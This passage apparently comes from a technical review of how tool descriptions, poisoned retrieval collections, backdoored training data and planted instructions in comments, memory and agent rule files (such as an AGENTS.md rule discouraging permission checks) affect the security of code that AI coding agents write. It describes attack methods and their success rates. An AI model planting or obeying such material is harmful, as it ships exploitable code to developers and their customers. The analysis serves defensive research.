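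The differences for functionality, accuracy and completeness are far too large to be chance. The paper marks the difference for conciseness as significant, but it could be chance, since a chi-squared test on 106 and 91 choices out of 1,000 gives a p-value of about 0.26.

The accuracy result is odd because the model never sees the tool's code, so it can't check whether a description is true. It must have responded to differences in the text, such as more specific accounts of the parameters. A specific but false description might be chosen just as often. It would cause errors later, when the model passes a wrong argument or misreads a result, but the experiment ended once the model had chosen a tool. The experiment also couldn't test the effect of repeated names, the most common fault, because the researchers had hidden the names.

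A more realistic test used ten groups of five real servers that do the same job, such as handling files or calendars. The test changed one server's description in each group to meet the paper's standard and left the other four alone. The model chose the rewritten server for 72% of 1,000 requests, with averages from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems. The reported gain of 260% compares this with the 20% expected from random choice. Because the test didn't measure how often the model chose each server before the rewrite, the gain may be too high or too low for any particular server.

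A high share also doesn't show that the chosen tool is better. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that some edits to a tool's description alone could drastically increase how often models used it. When a coding agent has two database servers to choose from, the one with the better description may be less suitable or less secure.

### Does the agent finish more tasks?

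Hasan and colleagues use two versions of a share-price server to illustrate how wording can affect a tool's arguments. The original description lets the model give either a period or a start and end, but defines only the period. When a user asks about last March, the agent requests several years of prices. The second version defines a start date and an end date and gives their format, and the agent requests only the dates it needs. The example does not measure the effect of wording, and the second version changed the tool's parameters as well as the text.

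They then tested rewritten descriptions on MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in areas such as finance, web search and repository management. GPT-4.1-mini expanded the description of every tool to cover its purpose, guidelines for use, limitations, parameters and examples. The task success rate rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points. But performance fell in one in six cases, and the median number of steps rose by 67%.

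Some of the gain in success could come from differences between the two sets of runs being compared, rather than from the new descriptions. For three of the four models, the researchers ran only the new descriptions and compared the results with averages from the original benchmark study, which used a different web search server. Shorter descriptions often did as well as the full ones, and no combination of components was best for every model and type of task.

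In *AT-AT*, Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) questioned how much a description can do on its own. Their system, built at Netflix, has a coding agent read records of past runs, look for repeated failures and edit the tools. They tried it on a benchmark of customer service tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the service agent and 30 attempts at each task. In one condition, the system could edit only the descriptions, while in another it could also edit the tools' code.

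| Type of task | Original tools | Descriptions edited | Descriptions and code edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 52.2% | 51.3% | 59.2% |
| Retail | 77.0% | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Telecom | 29.5% | 31.2% | 36.8% |

The only statistically significant change was the rise on telecom tasks when the system could edit the code as well as the descriptions (p = 0.003). The full system also got some of the past runs in its prompt, while the description-only system had to open them as files, which may account for part of the gap.

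One pair of runs shows a problem that the edited descriptions did not fix. A customer falsely claimed to have booked a flight ten hours earlier and demanded a refund. In both runs, the agent looked up the booking with the same tool. With the original code, the tool returned the booking date, and the agent accepted the claim anyway. With the edited code, the tool also returned the number of hours since the booking, about 321, and a flag showing that the 24-hour refund limit had passed, and the agent refused the refund.

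Likewise, the description of `find_invoices` can warn that the list includes cancelled invoices, but having the tool leave them out by default is more reliable. A good description also can't make up for a server that doesn't work. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, studied 407 reports of MCP-related bugs in projects that provide servers, and they advise developers to validate what their tools return.

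The Netflix team also edited only the descriptions on three servers the company uses, and tested each server on 5 to 11 real requests. Tool calls fell by 24% to 33%, and cost per session fell by 18% to 38%. Successful tasks rose from 6 to 8 out of 11 on one server and didn't change on the other two, one of which had no successes before or after the edits. These samples are very small, but the fall in tool calls contrasts with the extra steps in Hasan and colleagues' experiment.

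The difference may come from what each team added. Hasan and colleagues filled in every component of every description, whether or not agents had trouble with the tool. Ravichandran and colleagues edited descriptions in response to failures in the logs. Similarly, general material in instruction files raised costs, while a specific warning about a slow test suite apparently saved time. Repeated editing may add little, since *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) reports that one rewrite by a language model captured most of the available improvement in a production system.

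Only one of these experiments used a coding agent. Ravichandran and colleagues let their system edit the built-in tools of OpenCode, an open-source harness. The success rate on first attempts at TerminalBench-2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, rose from 49.3% to 51.4%, a gain small enough to be chance. The system could also change the tools' code, so the experiment doesn't show how much the descriptions alone contributed. The team did not test security.

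### Security warnings in tool descriptions

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines the descriptions of 1,856 tools from 100 server projects on GitHub. Only 130 descriptions (7%) gave any security guidance, such as a restriction on access or a warning about misuse. About 65% stated only the tool's basic function, in 15 tokens on average.

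The researchers also gathered 53 reported vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers. In 43, untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation, such as a database query or a request to another computer. Command injection, in which an attacker's input runs as a system command, accounts for 27. One tool in the Markdownify server has the description "Convert a webpage to markdown", but an attacker could also use it to fetch private pages from the server's own network.

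These flaws are in the servers' code, and the average repair changed 204 lines. Shi and colleagues propose SpellSmith, a defence that takes less work and changes the tool's description instead. From a tool's name, description and schema, SpellSmith identifies which sensitive operation the tool performs, which parameters could carry an attacker's input and which CWE classes might apply. It adds this information to the description, along with a policy on which requests the model should refuse. In another step, called reflection, the model reviews each proposed call before the harness runs it.

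They tested the defence on GPT-4o with 792 prompts designed to exploit the known vulnerabilities. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Added to the description | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| A general warning about such vulnerabilities | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| A warning about the wrong vulnerability | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| SpellSmith's warning | 6.69% | 0.04% |

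The wrong warning did nearly as well as the right one, and much better than the general one. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from making the model treat the request as suspect, rather than from correctly describing the flaw. Reflection alone did better than the best description alone, so it is probably the better choice for a developer who can add only one.

All 792 prompts were attacks, so a model that refused every request would have scored perfectly. A warning strong enough to make the model refuse attacks could also make it refuse ordinary requests to read a file or query a database, and the experiment doesn't show how often that happens. A new description also doesn't change the server's code, so anyone who can reach the server directly can still exploit the flaw.

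The experiment measured unsafe tool calls, not unsafe code. A warning that a parameter can carry an attacker's input might also lead a coding agent to validate that input in the code it writes. A one-sentence security hint in the prompt had roughly that effect in experiments by Sun and colleagues. That result may not carry over, because the hint applied to the agent's own code, while SpellSmith's warning concerns calls to someone else's tool.

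### When the agent writes programs that call tools

In a newer design called code execution with MCP, which Anthropic and Cloudflare have both introduced, the harness makes the tools available as functions that a program can call, instead of adding the result of each call to the context. Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, divide the process into four phases, using the example of computing summary statistics from a data file of several gigabytes:

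1. The agent receives the request, works out which servers are relevant and loads only the tool definitions it needs.
2. The model writes a single program that reads the file, filters the rows and computes the statistics.
3. The program runs in a separate environment and calls the MCP tools as functions. The rows it reads stay there.
4. The final result goes back to the model, which checks it against the request. If the program has failed, the model gets the error message and writes a new version.

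Felendler and colleagues compared the two designs on ten servers with several GPT models. Code execution used significantly fewer tokens and took less time, as expected, since the model no longer processes every intermediate result. They also found that code execution gives attackers many more openings, and they list 16 classes of attack. One reason is that the model can write any program around the calls, whereas a schema limits an ordinary call to a few defined arguments. Text that a server returns, including error messages, can also influence the next version of the program.

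The design makes good tool descriptions more important, because a tool's name, description and schema now document a programming interface. In ordinary use, a model that misunderstands what a tool returns can look at the first result and adjust, but a model that writes a program in one go has to assume the format in advance. Only 234 of the 1,856 tools that Shi and colleagues examined (13%) had an output schema, which defines that format.

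A wrong guess about a field's name will usually make the program crash, and the model can then fix it. A wrong guess about which records a tool returns is worse, because the program can run without an error. For example, if the agent's code adds up a customer's invoices from `find_invoices` without excluding cancelled ones, the model gets only the wrong total, without the individual invoices that might have revealed the mistake.

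Such a program is usually temporary and doesn't become part of the patch, but its result may, for instance if the agent uses the total as the expected value in a test. When a developer asks for a permanent connection to the same service, the agent may also reuse the program in the project, along with its assumptions.

### Servers that deliver documentation

Some MCP servers return documentation, such as a library's reference pages or a company's engineering guidance. These results shape the code much more directly than a tool description does, because documentation often contains samples for programmers to copy. The description's role is to get the agent to consult the server and ask the right question. For example, if the description doesn't mention that the documentation covers several versions of a library, the agent may not specify one and may write code for the wrong version.

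One of the three Netflix servers is of this kind and provides engineering guidance from indexed documentation and code. It is the one on which agents completed more tasks after the edits, and they made 76 tool calls instead of 114. A language model judged whether each task had succeeded, and Ravichandran and colleagues did not test any resulting code for vulnerabilities. Better descriptions may help agents find guidance more efficiently, but their effect on the security of the code they write from it is unknown.

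That effect probably depends mostly on the code samples in a library's documentation. A sample may match the new code even more closely than the functions agents copied in the experiments by Sun and colleagues, and its author may have left out access checks to keep it short. If the agent treats the sample like an existing function in the project, it becomes an insecure exemplar. A clearer tool description would then result in more insecure code, because it would lead more agents to the sample.

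## What happens when vulnerable examples are planted?

An attacker could publish a code sample that deliberately leaves out an access check. This is a form of poisoning, which means planting code or text, such as instructions in ordinary language, in an agent's inputs to change what it produces.

Suppose the invoicing company's coding assistant retrieves examples from a collection of functions gathered from public repositories. An attacker publishes a function that lets customers download documents but never checks who owns them, and the function ends up in the collection. When a developer asks for the export endpoint, the retriever may return that function as the closest match, and the model may copy it along with the flaw. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, the prompt or the company's own code. The function has to work, though, because a developer would discard a broken endpoint.

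Models already copy weaknesses that got into a project by accident, and this attack relies on the same mistake. But an attacker can choose which task to target and which weakness to spread.

### Five conditions

The attack does damage only if five things happen in order: the collection stores the example, the retriever returns it, the model imitates its weakness, the developer accepts the code, and the company ships it. The probability of damage is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each estimated assuming the earlier ones have happened. The numbers in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

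| Condition | Illustrative probability | Chance that everything so far has happened |
|---|---|---|
| The collection stores the example | 10% | 10% |
| The retriever returns it for a matching request | 30% | 3% |
| The model imitates the weakness | 90% | 2.7% |
| The developer accepts the code | 50% | 1.35% |
| The company ships it | 70% | 0.9% |

With these numbers, the model copies the weakness nine times out of ten when it sees the example, but fewer than 1% of requests lead to a shipped vulnerability. If researchers put the example in the collection themselves and stop once the model has written its code, they measure only the second and third conditions.

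A low rate per request can still add up to a serious risk, because once the collection has stored the example, every matching request gives the attacker another chance. In the illustration, each of these requests has a 9.5% chance of ending in a shipped vulnerability. If developers made 20 matching requests and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one shipped vulnerability would be 86%. Since the example has only a 10% chance of being stored, the overall chance would be 8.6%.

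Some evidence suggests that the last two conditions can hold. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) cites earlier research that traced insecure snippets from informal sources, such as the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, into a substantial fraction of production Android apps. Human developers had copied those snippets, and people often review agents' code only lightly. The same paper notes that scanning and review can at least find openly insecure code, although static analysis missed many of the exploitable programs in CASE-Bench.

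### Planting existing vulnerable code

The first large study of this threat was *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by much the same team that later built CodeGuarder. It used 12,053 functions in C, C++, Java and Python, each with a vulnerable version and a fixed one from a real project. The clean collection held only the fixed versions. To poison it, the team added those vulnerable versions in the dataset that resembled the request.

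The team compared two retrievers, one that uses embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) and one that matches words. Each gave the model one example per request. A language model judged whether the new code was vulnerable. The table shows the share of vulnerable code with a clean collection and with one planted example added per request.

| Model | Embeddings, clean | Embeddings, one planted | Word matching, clean | Word matching, one planted |
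|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 27% | 30% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18% | 34% | 22% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 25% | 44% | 28% | 33% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 29% | 48% | 27% | 33% |

One planted example raised the vulnerable share of CodeLlama's code by 19 percentage points, from 29% to 48%. The abstract highlights the 48% figure, stating that one poisoned example can compromise up to that share of the generated code.

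The retrieval step accounts for much of the difference between the two halves of the table. The embedding retriever returned vulnerable code for 38% of requests, and the word-matching retriever for only 5%. With embeddings, the average rise across the four models was 17.5 points. If the other 62% of requests were unaffected, the vulnerable example turned secure code into vulnerable code in a little under half the cases where the retriever returned it.

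Word matching looks safer here mainly because it retrieves poorly. It ranked the relevant function first for 14% of requests, compared with 79% for embeddings. With nine planted examples per request, word matching returned vulnerable code for 7% of requests, yet the share of Llama 3's code that was vulnerable rose by 11 percentage points. Something besides the retrieved examples seems to account for part of that rise.

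The attack became much harder when the attacker couldn't predict the requests. In that case, the team planted vulnerable functions that resembled common kinds of code in the collection. Adding about 2,400 of them, or 20% of the collection's original size, raised CodeLlama's rate from 29% to 36% with embeddings. The team needed 9,642 planted functions to show the model vulnerable code for 35% of requests, while one function matched to each request achieved 38%. Knowing what developers will ask for therefore helps an attacker a great deal, and Lin and colleagues suggest that attackers could learn this from a project's public requirements or code review discussions.

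The share of vulnerable outputs also varied by type of weakness. When the attacker knew the request and the retriever returned vulnerable code, 71% of the outputs in the Missing Authorization class were vulnerable, compared with 36% for unrestricted file uploads. Missing authorization is the weakness that threatens the export endpoint.

None of these programs had to pass a test or resist an exploit. Human reviewers checked samples of the judge's verdicts and found 72% to 84% of them accurate, depending on the language. Random errors of this size would usually make the difference between a clean and a poisoned collection look smaller than it is, so the finding that planted examples do harm is fairly reliable, but the absolute rates are much less so.

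### Examples written for the task

In the 2025 study, the attacker could only plant existing vulnerable code, which might fit the request poorly. *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) tested examples that were each prepared for a specific task and contained a chosen weakness.

The experiment used 85 planted functions, 65 in Java and 20 in C, covering ten CWE classes that included SQL injection, path traversal and buffer overflow. These joined a clean collection of 12,053 fixed functions and made up 0.7% of the total. For each request, an embedding retriever selected candidates, a second model reranked them, and the top three went into the prompt. Three open-weight models each answered 85 ordinary requests, one for each planted function. An attack counted as successful if the planted function was among the three examples and a judging model, GLM-5.1, found the intended weakness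 in the new code.

All 85 planted functions reached the prompt.

| Model | Clean collection | Planted examples | Planted examples with CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 13B | 25 of 85 (29%) | 79 of 85 (93%) | 60 of 85 (71%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | Not measured | 68 of 85 (80%) | 51 of 85 (60%) |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Not measured | 68 of 85 (80%) | 34 of 85 (40%) |

The planted examples raised the rate by 64 points for Code Llama. The increase for the other two models is unknown because the clean comparison covered only Code Llama. The effect also varied by weakness. Code Llama's code had the input-validation weakness in none of the ten clean runs and all ten poisoned runs. Unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data, rose only from three runs to five.

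The planted functions came with comments that wrongly described the code as safe. These comments made little difference. Without them, Code Llama still produced the chosen weakness in 77 of 85 cases, so it seems to have followed the code itself. Qwen's output was also much closer to the planted functions (0.594 on a measure of code similarity) than to the safe functions they were based on (0.169).

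That gap is a reason for caution about the clean baseline. If a planted function differed from its safe original only in one security check, the model's code should have resembled both about equally. The two versions may therefore have differed in other ways too, and the safe ones may have matched the requests less well. If so, some of the 64-point increase could come from giving the model a more relevant example to copy.

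The 0.7% figure overstates how efficient the attack is. A retriever ranks functions by how well they match the request, so a single close match can reach the prompt however large the collection is. It is then one of only three examples the model sees. The requests also described what the planted functions do, so perfect retrieval isn't surprising. Rewording the requests didn't change retrieval and reduced Code Llama's vulnerable outputs only from 79 to 78, but the reworded requests still asked for the same functionality.

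A better test of the whole attack used 50 programming tasks from another benchmark. The planted functions had not been written for these tasks, though the tasks covered the same CWE classes. Planted functions reached the prompt for eight of the 50 tasks, and the model imitated the weakness in six of those eight (75%), so the attack succeeded in 12% of all tasks. That figure does not account for whether the code would be stored, accepted and shipped.

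### How much the defence helped

CodeGuarder adds security lessons to the prompt but doesn't remove suspicious code from the collection. With Code Llama, 84 of the 85 planted functions still reached the model. The prompt then contained both general advice on avoiding a weakness and a worked example with that same weakness.

The advice helped Qwen most, cutting its vulnerable outputs from 68 to 34. It prevented 19 of Code Llama's 79 vulnerable outputs, leaving a rate more than twice the clean baseline. Gadey and colleagues suggest that CodeGuarder works better with a general-purpose model than with the two specialised for code, but three models are too few to tell. Qwen is also the newest of the three, which could matter as much.

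The results depend heavily on which model judges the code. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 flagged the weakness in 100% of the Qwen outputs without CodeGuarder and 61% with it, while GLM-5.1 flagged it in 80% and 40% of the same outputs. Both sets of judgments show a large benefit from CodeGuarder, but they differ by about 20 points on how much vulnerable code remains. Neither judge ran an exploit to confirm the weakness.

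### What the newer study changes

Gadey and colleagues compare their Code Llama results with those of a 2025 study on four shared CWE classes. They report average success rates of 97% for their attack and 67% for the earlier one, but the two rates are not directly comparable. The 67% comes from thousands of functions in four languages, combines two retrievers and excludes every request for which the retriever returned only secure code. Gadey and colleagues used 35 selected Java tasks for these classes. They also say that the earlier attack often needed several planted examples per request, but the 2025 study's best-known result used one.

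The main advance is in getting vulnerable examples retrieved. In 2025, an attacker who knew the request and planted one function got a vulnerable example in front of the model only 38% of the time. Functions prepared for the task were retrieved every time. Models also seem to have imitated the planted code more often, though the different tasks and judges make it hard to say by how much. An attacker who can predict a request is therefore no longer limited to vulnerable code that already exists.

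The planted code may not need to be vulnerable. Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *XOXO* that altering shared code without changing its behaviour can lead assistants to write buggy or vulnerable code.

### The older threat of poisoned training data

Research on poisoning code models began with their training data. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks in which the attacker controls a small fraction of the data used to train or fine-tune a model. The model then learns to write vulnerable code for certain ordinary tasks, or only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. This attacker has to plant the material before training, and the effect follows the model into every project that uses it. Someone who poisons a retrieval collection can act after training, but reaches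 only the users of that collection, and deleting the example stops it from influencing new code. Yan and colleagues built a scanner that queries a model to see whether it keeps producing a given weakness, and report over 97% detection accuracy across 117 models. Such a scan would not reveal an example planted in a retrieval collection, because the model itself is not poisoned.

### Does this carry over to coding agents?

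In both retrieval studies, a retriever selected examples once and the model wrote a single answer. Gadey and colleagues also turned off the models' built-in reasoning. A coding agent searches, tests and revises for itself, so the probability of each step could be quite different.

Getting a vulnerable example stored where an agent will find it is probably harder. An agent mostly searches the project's own repository, where a stranger's code normally needs someone's approval. But it may also read the source of installed libraries, documentation from MCP servers or web pages, and much of that comes from people the developer doesn't know.

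Retrieval is also less certain, because the attacker has to anticipate the agent's searches as well as the developer's request. In CASE-Bench, agents came across an insecure example in about half of the runs where the project had one, compared with 85 out of 85 in *CodePoisonRAG*. However, nobody had written the CASE-Bench examples to match the task.

The best evidence on imitation comes from Sun and colleagues. Their agents used much newer models and did their own searching, and they still copied weaknesses. But all the related code in the study's insecure condition was vulnerable, while an attacker might control only one function in an otherwise carefully written project.

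Functional tests don't help much, because code copied from a working function will usually pass them. If the agent makes a mistake while copying, the tests may even help it fix the mistake while leaving the vulnerability in place.

Studies of question answering give some reason to expect agents to resist planted material better than plain retrieval systems do. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, planted one false document per question in a collection of Wikipedia passages and tested four systems, all using GPT-5-mini, on 921 questions. The false documents misled the plain retrieval system on 81.9% of the questions that system had previously answered correctly. The figure was 24.4% for a system that works through all the material on a topic piece by piece, and an agent that could search repeatedly fell in between. The agent's advantage may shrink as attackers adapt. Choi, Kim and colleagues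 (2026), in *KidnapRAG*, agree that agents withstand earlier poisoning attacks better, but their own attack, designed for agents, succeeded more often than the earlier ones.

This resistance probably doesn't extend to code. A false document contradicts the true ones, so an agent that reads more documents may notice the conflict. Two download functions, one with an ownership check and one without, don't contradict each other, because both return the correct file when its owner requests it. The agent would have to notice the difference and work out that the check is there for security.

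Seeing the secure version may still help, since it gives the agent something better to copy. In CASE-Bench, adding an insecure example alongside the safeguard raised the share of correct but exploitable code by only 6.3 percentage points. That figure is probably a better estimate of the effect of one planted function in an otherwise carefully written repository than the 64-point rise for Code Llama. An example written to match the task could do more harm.

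## What happens when instructions are planted?

If a coding agent obeys text it finds in a comment or an instruction file, an attacker could get it to write vulnerable code in someone else's project by planting a sentence that discourages a safeguard. This is a form of indirect prompt injection. Most research on such attacks concerns a single harmful action, such as sending a password file to a stranger, but here the result is a weakness that stays in the code.

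Suppose an outside contributor to the invoicing service proposes a change to AGENTS.md that includes a rule discouraging permission checks in endpoints, and a maintainer accepts it. Later, a developer asks for the export endpoint with the usual prompt. If the agent follows the rule, customers can download one another's invoices, and the functional tests still pass. A scanner checking the contribution for vulnerable code would have found none.

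The usual protections against injection don't fit this case well. A harness can require the developer's approval before the agent opens a credentials file or contacts an unknown server, but the agent can leave out a check without making a suspicious tool call, because it is only editing a file the developer wanted it to edit. Deleting the planted rule afterwards doesn't repair the endpoint, and other agents may copy the endpoint's code.

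Two studies from October 2026 tested planted instructions and got very different results. Small models in *Hidden in the Comments* wrote vulnerable code most of the time when a comment contained an insecure instruction. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) gave coding agents malicious instruction files and found no consistent effect on security. Much of the difference probably comes from how each study made its comparison.

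### Comments that ask for insecure code

The first study tested ten models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. In the attack condition, each model completed 700 partly finished request handlers in Flask, a Python framework for web applications. Each handler contained a comment with an instruction to do something insecure, and the instructions covered ten classes of weakness, including SQL injection and path traversal. In the other condition, each model completed 700 ordinary Python tasks with harmless comments.

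Five detectors, ranging from static analysis tools to a small language model, then examined the code. A completion counted as vulnerable if any detector reported a weakness of medium severity or worse. Depending on the model, 77.4% to 92.3% of the completions were vulnerable in the attack condition, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on the ordinary tasks. Between 86% and 91% of the vulnerable completions had a weakness the detectors rated high or critical.

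One detector used hand-written patterns that might have matched the requested weaknesses too closely. Without that detector, the attack rate was still about 62% to 79% for eight models and 46% to 54% for the other two.

Training a model to follow instructions doesn't seem to cause the problem. Four of the ten models were base models, trained only to continue text, and their average rate was 86.5%, compared with 84.5% for the six also trained to follow instructions. The researchers tested three models before and after that training, and the later versions were vulnerable 2.7 to 8.1 percentage points less often.

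It is much harder to say how many of these weaknesses the comments caused. Every attack task was a web handler in which a user's input reaches a dangerous operation, while most of the ordinary tasks offered little opportunity for a vulnerability. A model prone to writing insecure code would therefore produce more vulnerabilities on the attack tasks even if all the comments were harmless. The researchers did not run the same handlers with harmless comments, which would have isolated the effect of the instruction. They acknowledge that the 17- to 49-fold difference between the conditions combines the effects of the instruction and the task.

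Other studies suggest that the missing baseline could be high. Pearce and colleagues found weaknesses in roughly 40% of Copilot's completions in security-relevant scenarios. In *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that ChatGPT and Gemini wrote vulnerable code in 53% and 55% of attempts at security-sensitive Python tasks, without any insecure instruction. If the baseline for the Flask handlers were between 40% and 55%, the comments would account for a rise of about 22 to 52 percentage points, not the full 74 to 88 points between the two conditions. This is only a rough guide, since the models, tasks and detectors all differ, but it suggests that the comments did substantial harm and that comparing the two conditions greatly overstates it.

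The researchers give two reasons for not running the paired test. One is that when the code around the comment already contains the exploitable pattern, a detector would flag the completed handler whether the comment asked for secure or insecure code, which also suggests a high baseline.

Another problem is that the comment defined the task. The prompt told the model to complete the parts that the comment marked, and nothing else stated what the function should do, so a model that ignored the comment could not have finished the job. The test is closer to a developer asking for something dangerous and getting it than to an agent being misled by a stranger's note in another file. The researchers acknowledge that they measured whether models follow such instructions, not the success rate of a full attack.

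In a test with 30 handlers and two of the models, moving the comment to the top or bottom of the file changed the vulnerable share by no more than about seven percentage points, and none of the differences was significant. The prompt still directed the model to the comment in each position.

### Screening the output

A developer could run a detector on each completion and reject whatever it flags. The researchers tried three of their five detectors this way.

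| Screen | Vulnerable completions missed |
|---|---|
| Bandit, a static analysis tool for Python | 78.6% to 79.3% |
| Analysis that traces untrusted input through the code | 67.9% to 68.6% |
| Small language model as judge | 29.0% to 32.1% |
| All three together | 21.6% to 25.5% |

The lower figure in each row compares the screen with the verdict of all five detectors, including the screen itself, while the higher figure leaves the screen out of the verdict. Even the best single screen missed about a third of the vulnerable completions, and adding the two static tools caught only a few more.

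The true miss rate could be higher, because no human checked the verdicts and the table leaves out any weakness that all five detectors missed. Catching more weaknesses would also be less useful if the screen rejected a lot of secure code. The two static tools did much worse than the static analysis in CASE-Bench, which used queries written for each weakness.

### Preferences that an assistant remembers

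Insecure instructions can come from developers as well as attackers. Many chat assistants have a long-term memory that saves facts and preferences from one conversation and applies them in later ones. While debugging on a test machine, a developer at the invoicing company might tell an assistant to skip certificate checks, which confirm a server's identity. If the assistant stores that as a preference, it may leave the checks out of payment code a month later.

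Chen and colleagues tested this with ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok, on 100 tasks in Python and 94 in four other languages. For each task, they stored a preference for a relevant insecure coding practice, collected three answers, and then deleted the preference. They also ran the same tasks without a stored preference, which avoids the main problem with the Flask experiment.

Vulnerability rates rose for every assistant in every language, by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points. In Python, they rose by 13.8 points for ChatGPT, 11.3 for Gemini, 4.7 for Grok and 2.7 for Qwen. In JavaScript, Grok's rate rose from 51.2% to 91.3%. These figures average the rates for one, two and three attempts, counting a task as vulnerable if any attempt produced vulnerable code. The share of individual Python outputs that were vulnerable rose from 53.0% to 64.0% for ChatGPT and from 55.0% to 70.3% for Gemini.

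The assistants seldom told the user where the choice came from. ChatGPT mentioned the stored preference in 2.3% of its Python outputs and Gemini in 10.3%. When the researchers put the same preference in the user's prompt instead, both mentioned it in more than half their outputs and warned about the danger far more often. Vulnerable code also increased somewhat less.

The share of vulnerable outputs that carried a warning rose for both assistants in Chen and colleagues' study, from 22.0% to 27.6% for ChatGPT and from 13.9% to 15.2% for Gemini. Chen and colleagues conclude that memory weakens the assistants' tendency to warn, because this rate rose by less than the vulnerability rate. That comparison isn't sound, because the warning rate covers only vulnerable outputs. The share of all outputs that were vulnerable and had no warning did get worse. Based on the published rates, it rose from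 about 41% to 46% for ChatGPT and from about 47% to 60% for Gemini.

ChatGPT's code was just as vulnerable when the insecure preference was one of 15 stored preferences as when it was the only one. When users stated the opposite preference, ChatGPT replaced the old entry. Gemini kept both entries, but its code still returned to roughly its normal level of security. A filter that used a language model to check preferences before they were stored caught all 57 risky ones in the test. The test included no harmless preferences, so the filter's false-alarm rate is unknown.

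A real preference would match only some of a developer's tasks, so the average harm in daily use should be smaller than in the experiment. The study tested chat assistants, not coding agents, and the ChatGPT and Gemini results are from summer 2025, using GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The threat model has no attacker, but Chen and colleagues note that ChatGPT can store a preference it finds in a code comment, and the user who pastes in the code may not have written that comment.

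### Malicious instruction files

Santos de Moura and colleagues tested a more realistic attack on a coding agent. The developer's request was harmless, and the malicious guidance was in a separate file that the harness loaded automatically. For each of 12 CWE classes, they wrote two files that presented leaving out defensive checks as good engineering practice. In one file they recommended this in about 400 words, and in the other they insisted on it in 600 to 700.

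The tasks were 36 C and C++ tasks from SecRepoBench, three for each class. The three agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, OpenCode with Qwen 3.8 27B, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each agent attempted every task once with no file, once with the milder file and once with the more forceful one. A result counted as secure if the code compiled and a known crashing input no longer triggered the weakness.

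The files changed the share of secure results by between −8 and +6 percentage points. The share rose in four of the six comparisons (three agents, two files each). The largest change was three tasks.

The researchers then compared individual results with and without a malicious file, across 204 pairs of runs. Claude Code and DeepSeek each had 72 pairs, from 36 tasks and two malicious files. Qwen had 60, because six of its tasks lacked a result in at least one condition, nearly always after a timeout.

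| Security of the two runs in a pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same result with and without the file | 174 |
| Secure only without the file | 15 |
| Secure only with the file | 15 |

Only the 30 pairs that differ are evidence of the file's effect, and they split evenly, 15 to 15. If the file had no effect, each pair would be equally likely to favour the run with or without it, so we would expect about 15 to favour the run without the file, with a standard deviation of √(30 × ½ × ½) ≈ 2.7. A harmful file should raise that number, and a split of 21 to 9 would have been significant at the 5% level.

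Chance alone would give an even split, but that doesn't prove the files were harmless. A rough 95% interval for the average effect runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 5. The true uncertainty is larger because each run without a file appears in two pairs and all three agents worked on the same tasks.

The test is much weaker still for a single agent and file. Even if every change went the same way, at least six tasks would have to change for the result to be significant (2 × (½)⁶ ≈ 0.03, while five tasks give 0.06). Six of 36 tasks is 17 percentage points, so the test would probably have missed a file that lowered one agent's security by 10 points.

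The agents also ran each task only once per condition. A model can write the check in one run and omit it in the next with the same input, so some of the 30 differences would probably have appeared between two runs without any file. Without repeated runs, that variation can't be separated from the file's effect. Real effects in opposite directions could also cancel out, for instance if an agent followed the file on some tasks but treated it as suspicious, and so took more care, on others.

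The paper's boxed answer to its first research question is that the files slightly affected the security and functionality of the code. Its discussion says instead that the data can't show a significant effect, which is the better reading. The share of results that passed the functional tests stayed between 80% and 92% throughout, so the tests didn't show which results were insecure.

In some ways the set-up favoured the attacker. The malicious file was the only instruction file in the repository, and the researchers had refined it in a preliminary run. They also didn't test a harmless file for comparison, so they couldn't separate the effect of the bad advice from the effect of having any file at all.

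### Why the two studies disagree

| | *Hidden in the Comments* | Santos de Moura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Ten open-weight models, 3 to 13 billion parameters | Sonnet 5.5, Qwen 3.8 27B, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| Where the instruction is | In the code to be completed | In a separate file |
| What it says | What this function should do | A general rule about defensive checks |
| Setting | One completion | An agent working in a repository |
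| Code | Python web handlers | C and C++ projects |
| Counted as vulnerable | Any weakness of medium severity or worse that a detector reports | One known crash, or code that doesn't compile |
| Comparison | Different tasks | The same tasks |

The last row probably explains much of the gap, because the Flask study has no baseline for its own tasks. But borrowed baselines give a rough estimate of a 22 to 52 point rise, which would still be far from the average that Santos de Moura and colleagues found.

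Explicitness seems the most likely reason for the rest. A comment that specifies what to write leaves the model little to decide. With a general rule in a file, the agent must weigh the rule against the developer's request and work out which lines it applies to. Agents often fail to follow such rules even when they are harmless, as Tsuchida and colleagues found with their marker comment. The memory study fits this pattern. Its preferences were short, named a specific way of coding and matched the task, and they had a clear effect in a paired comparison.

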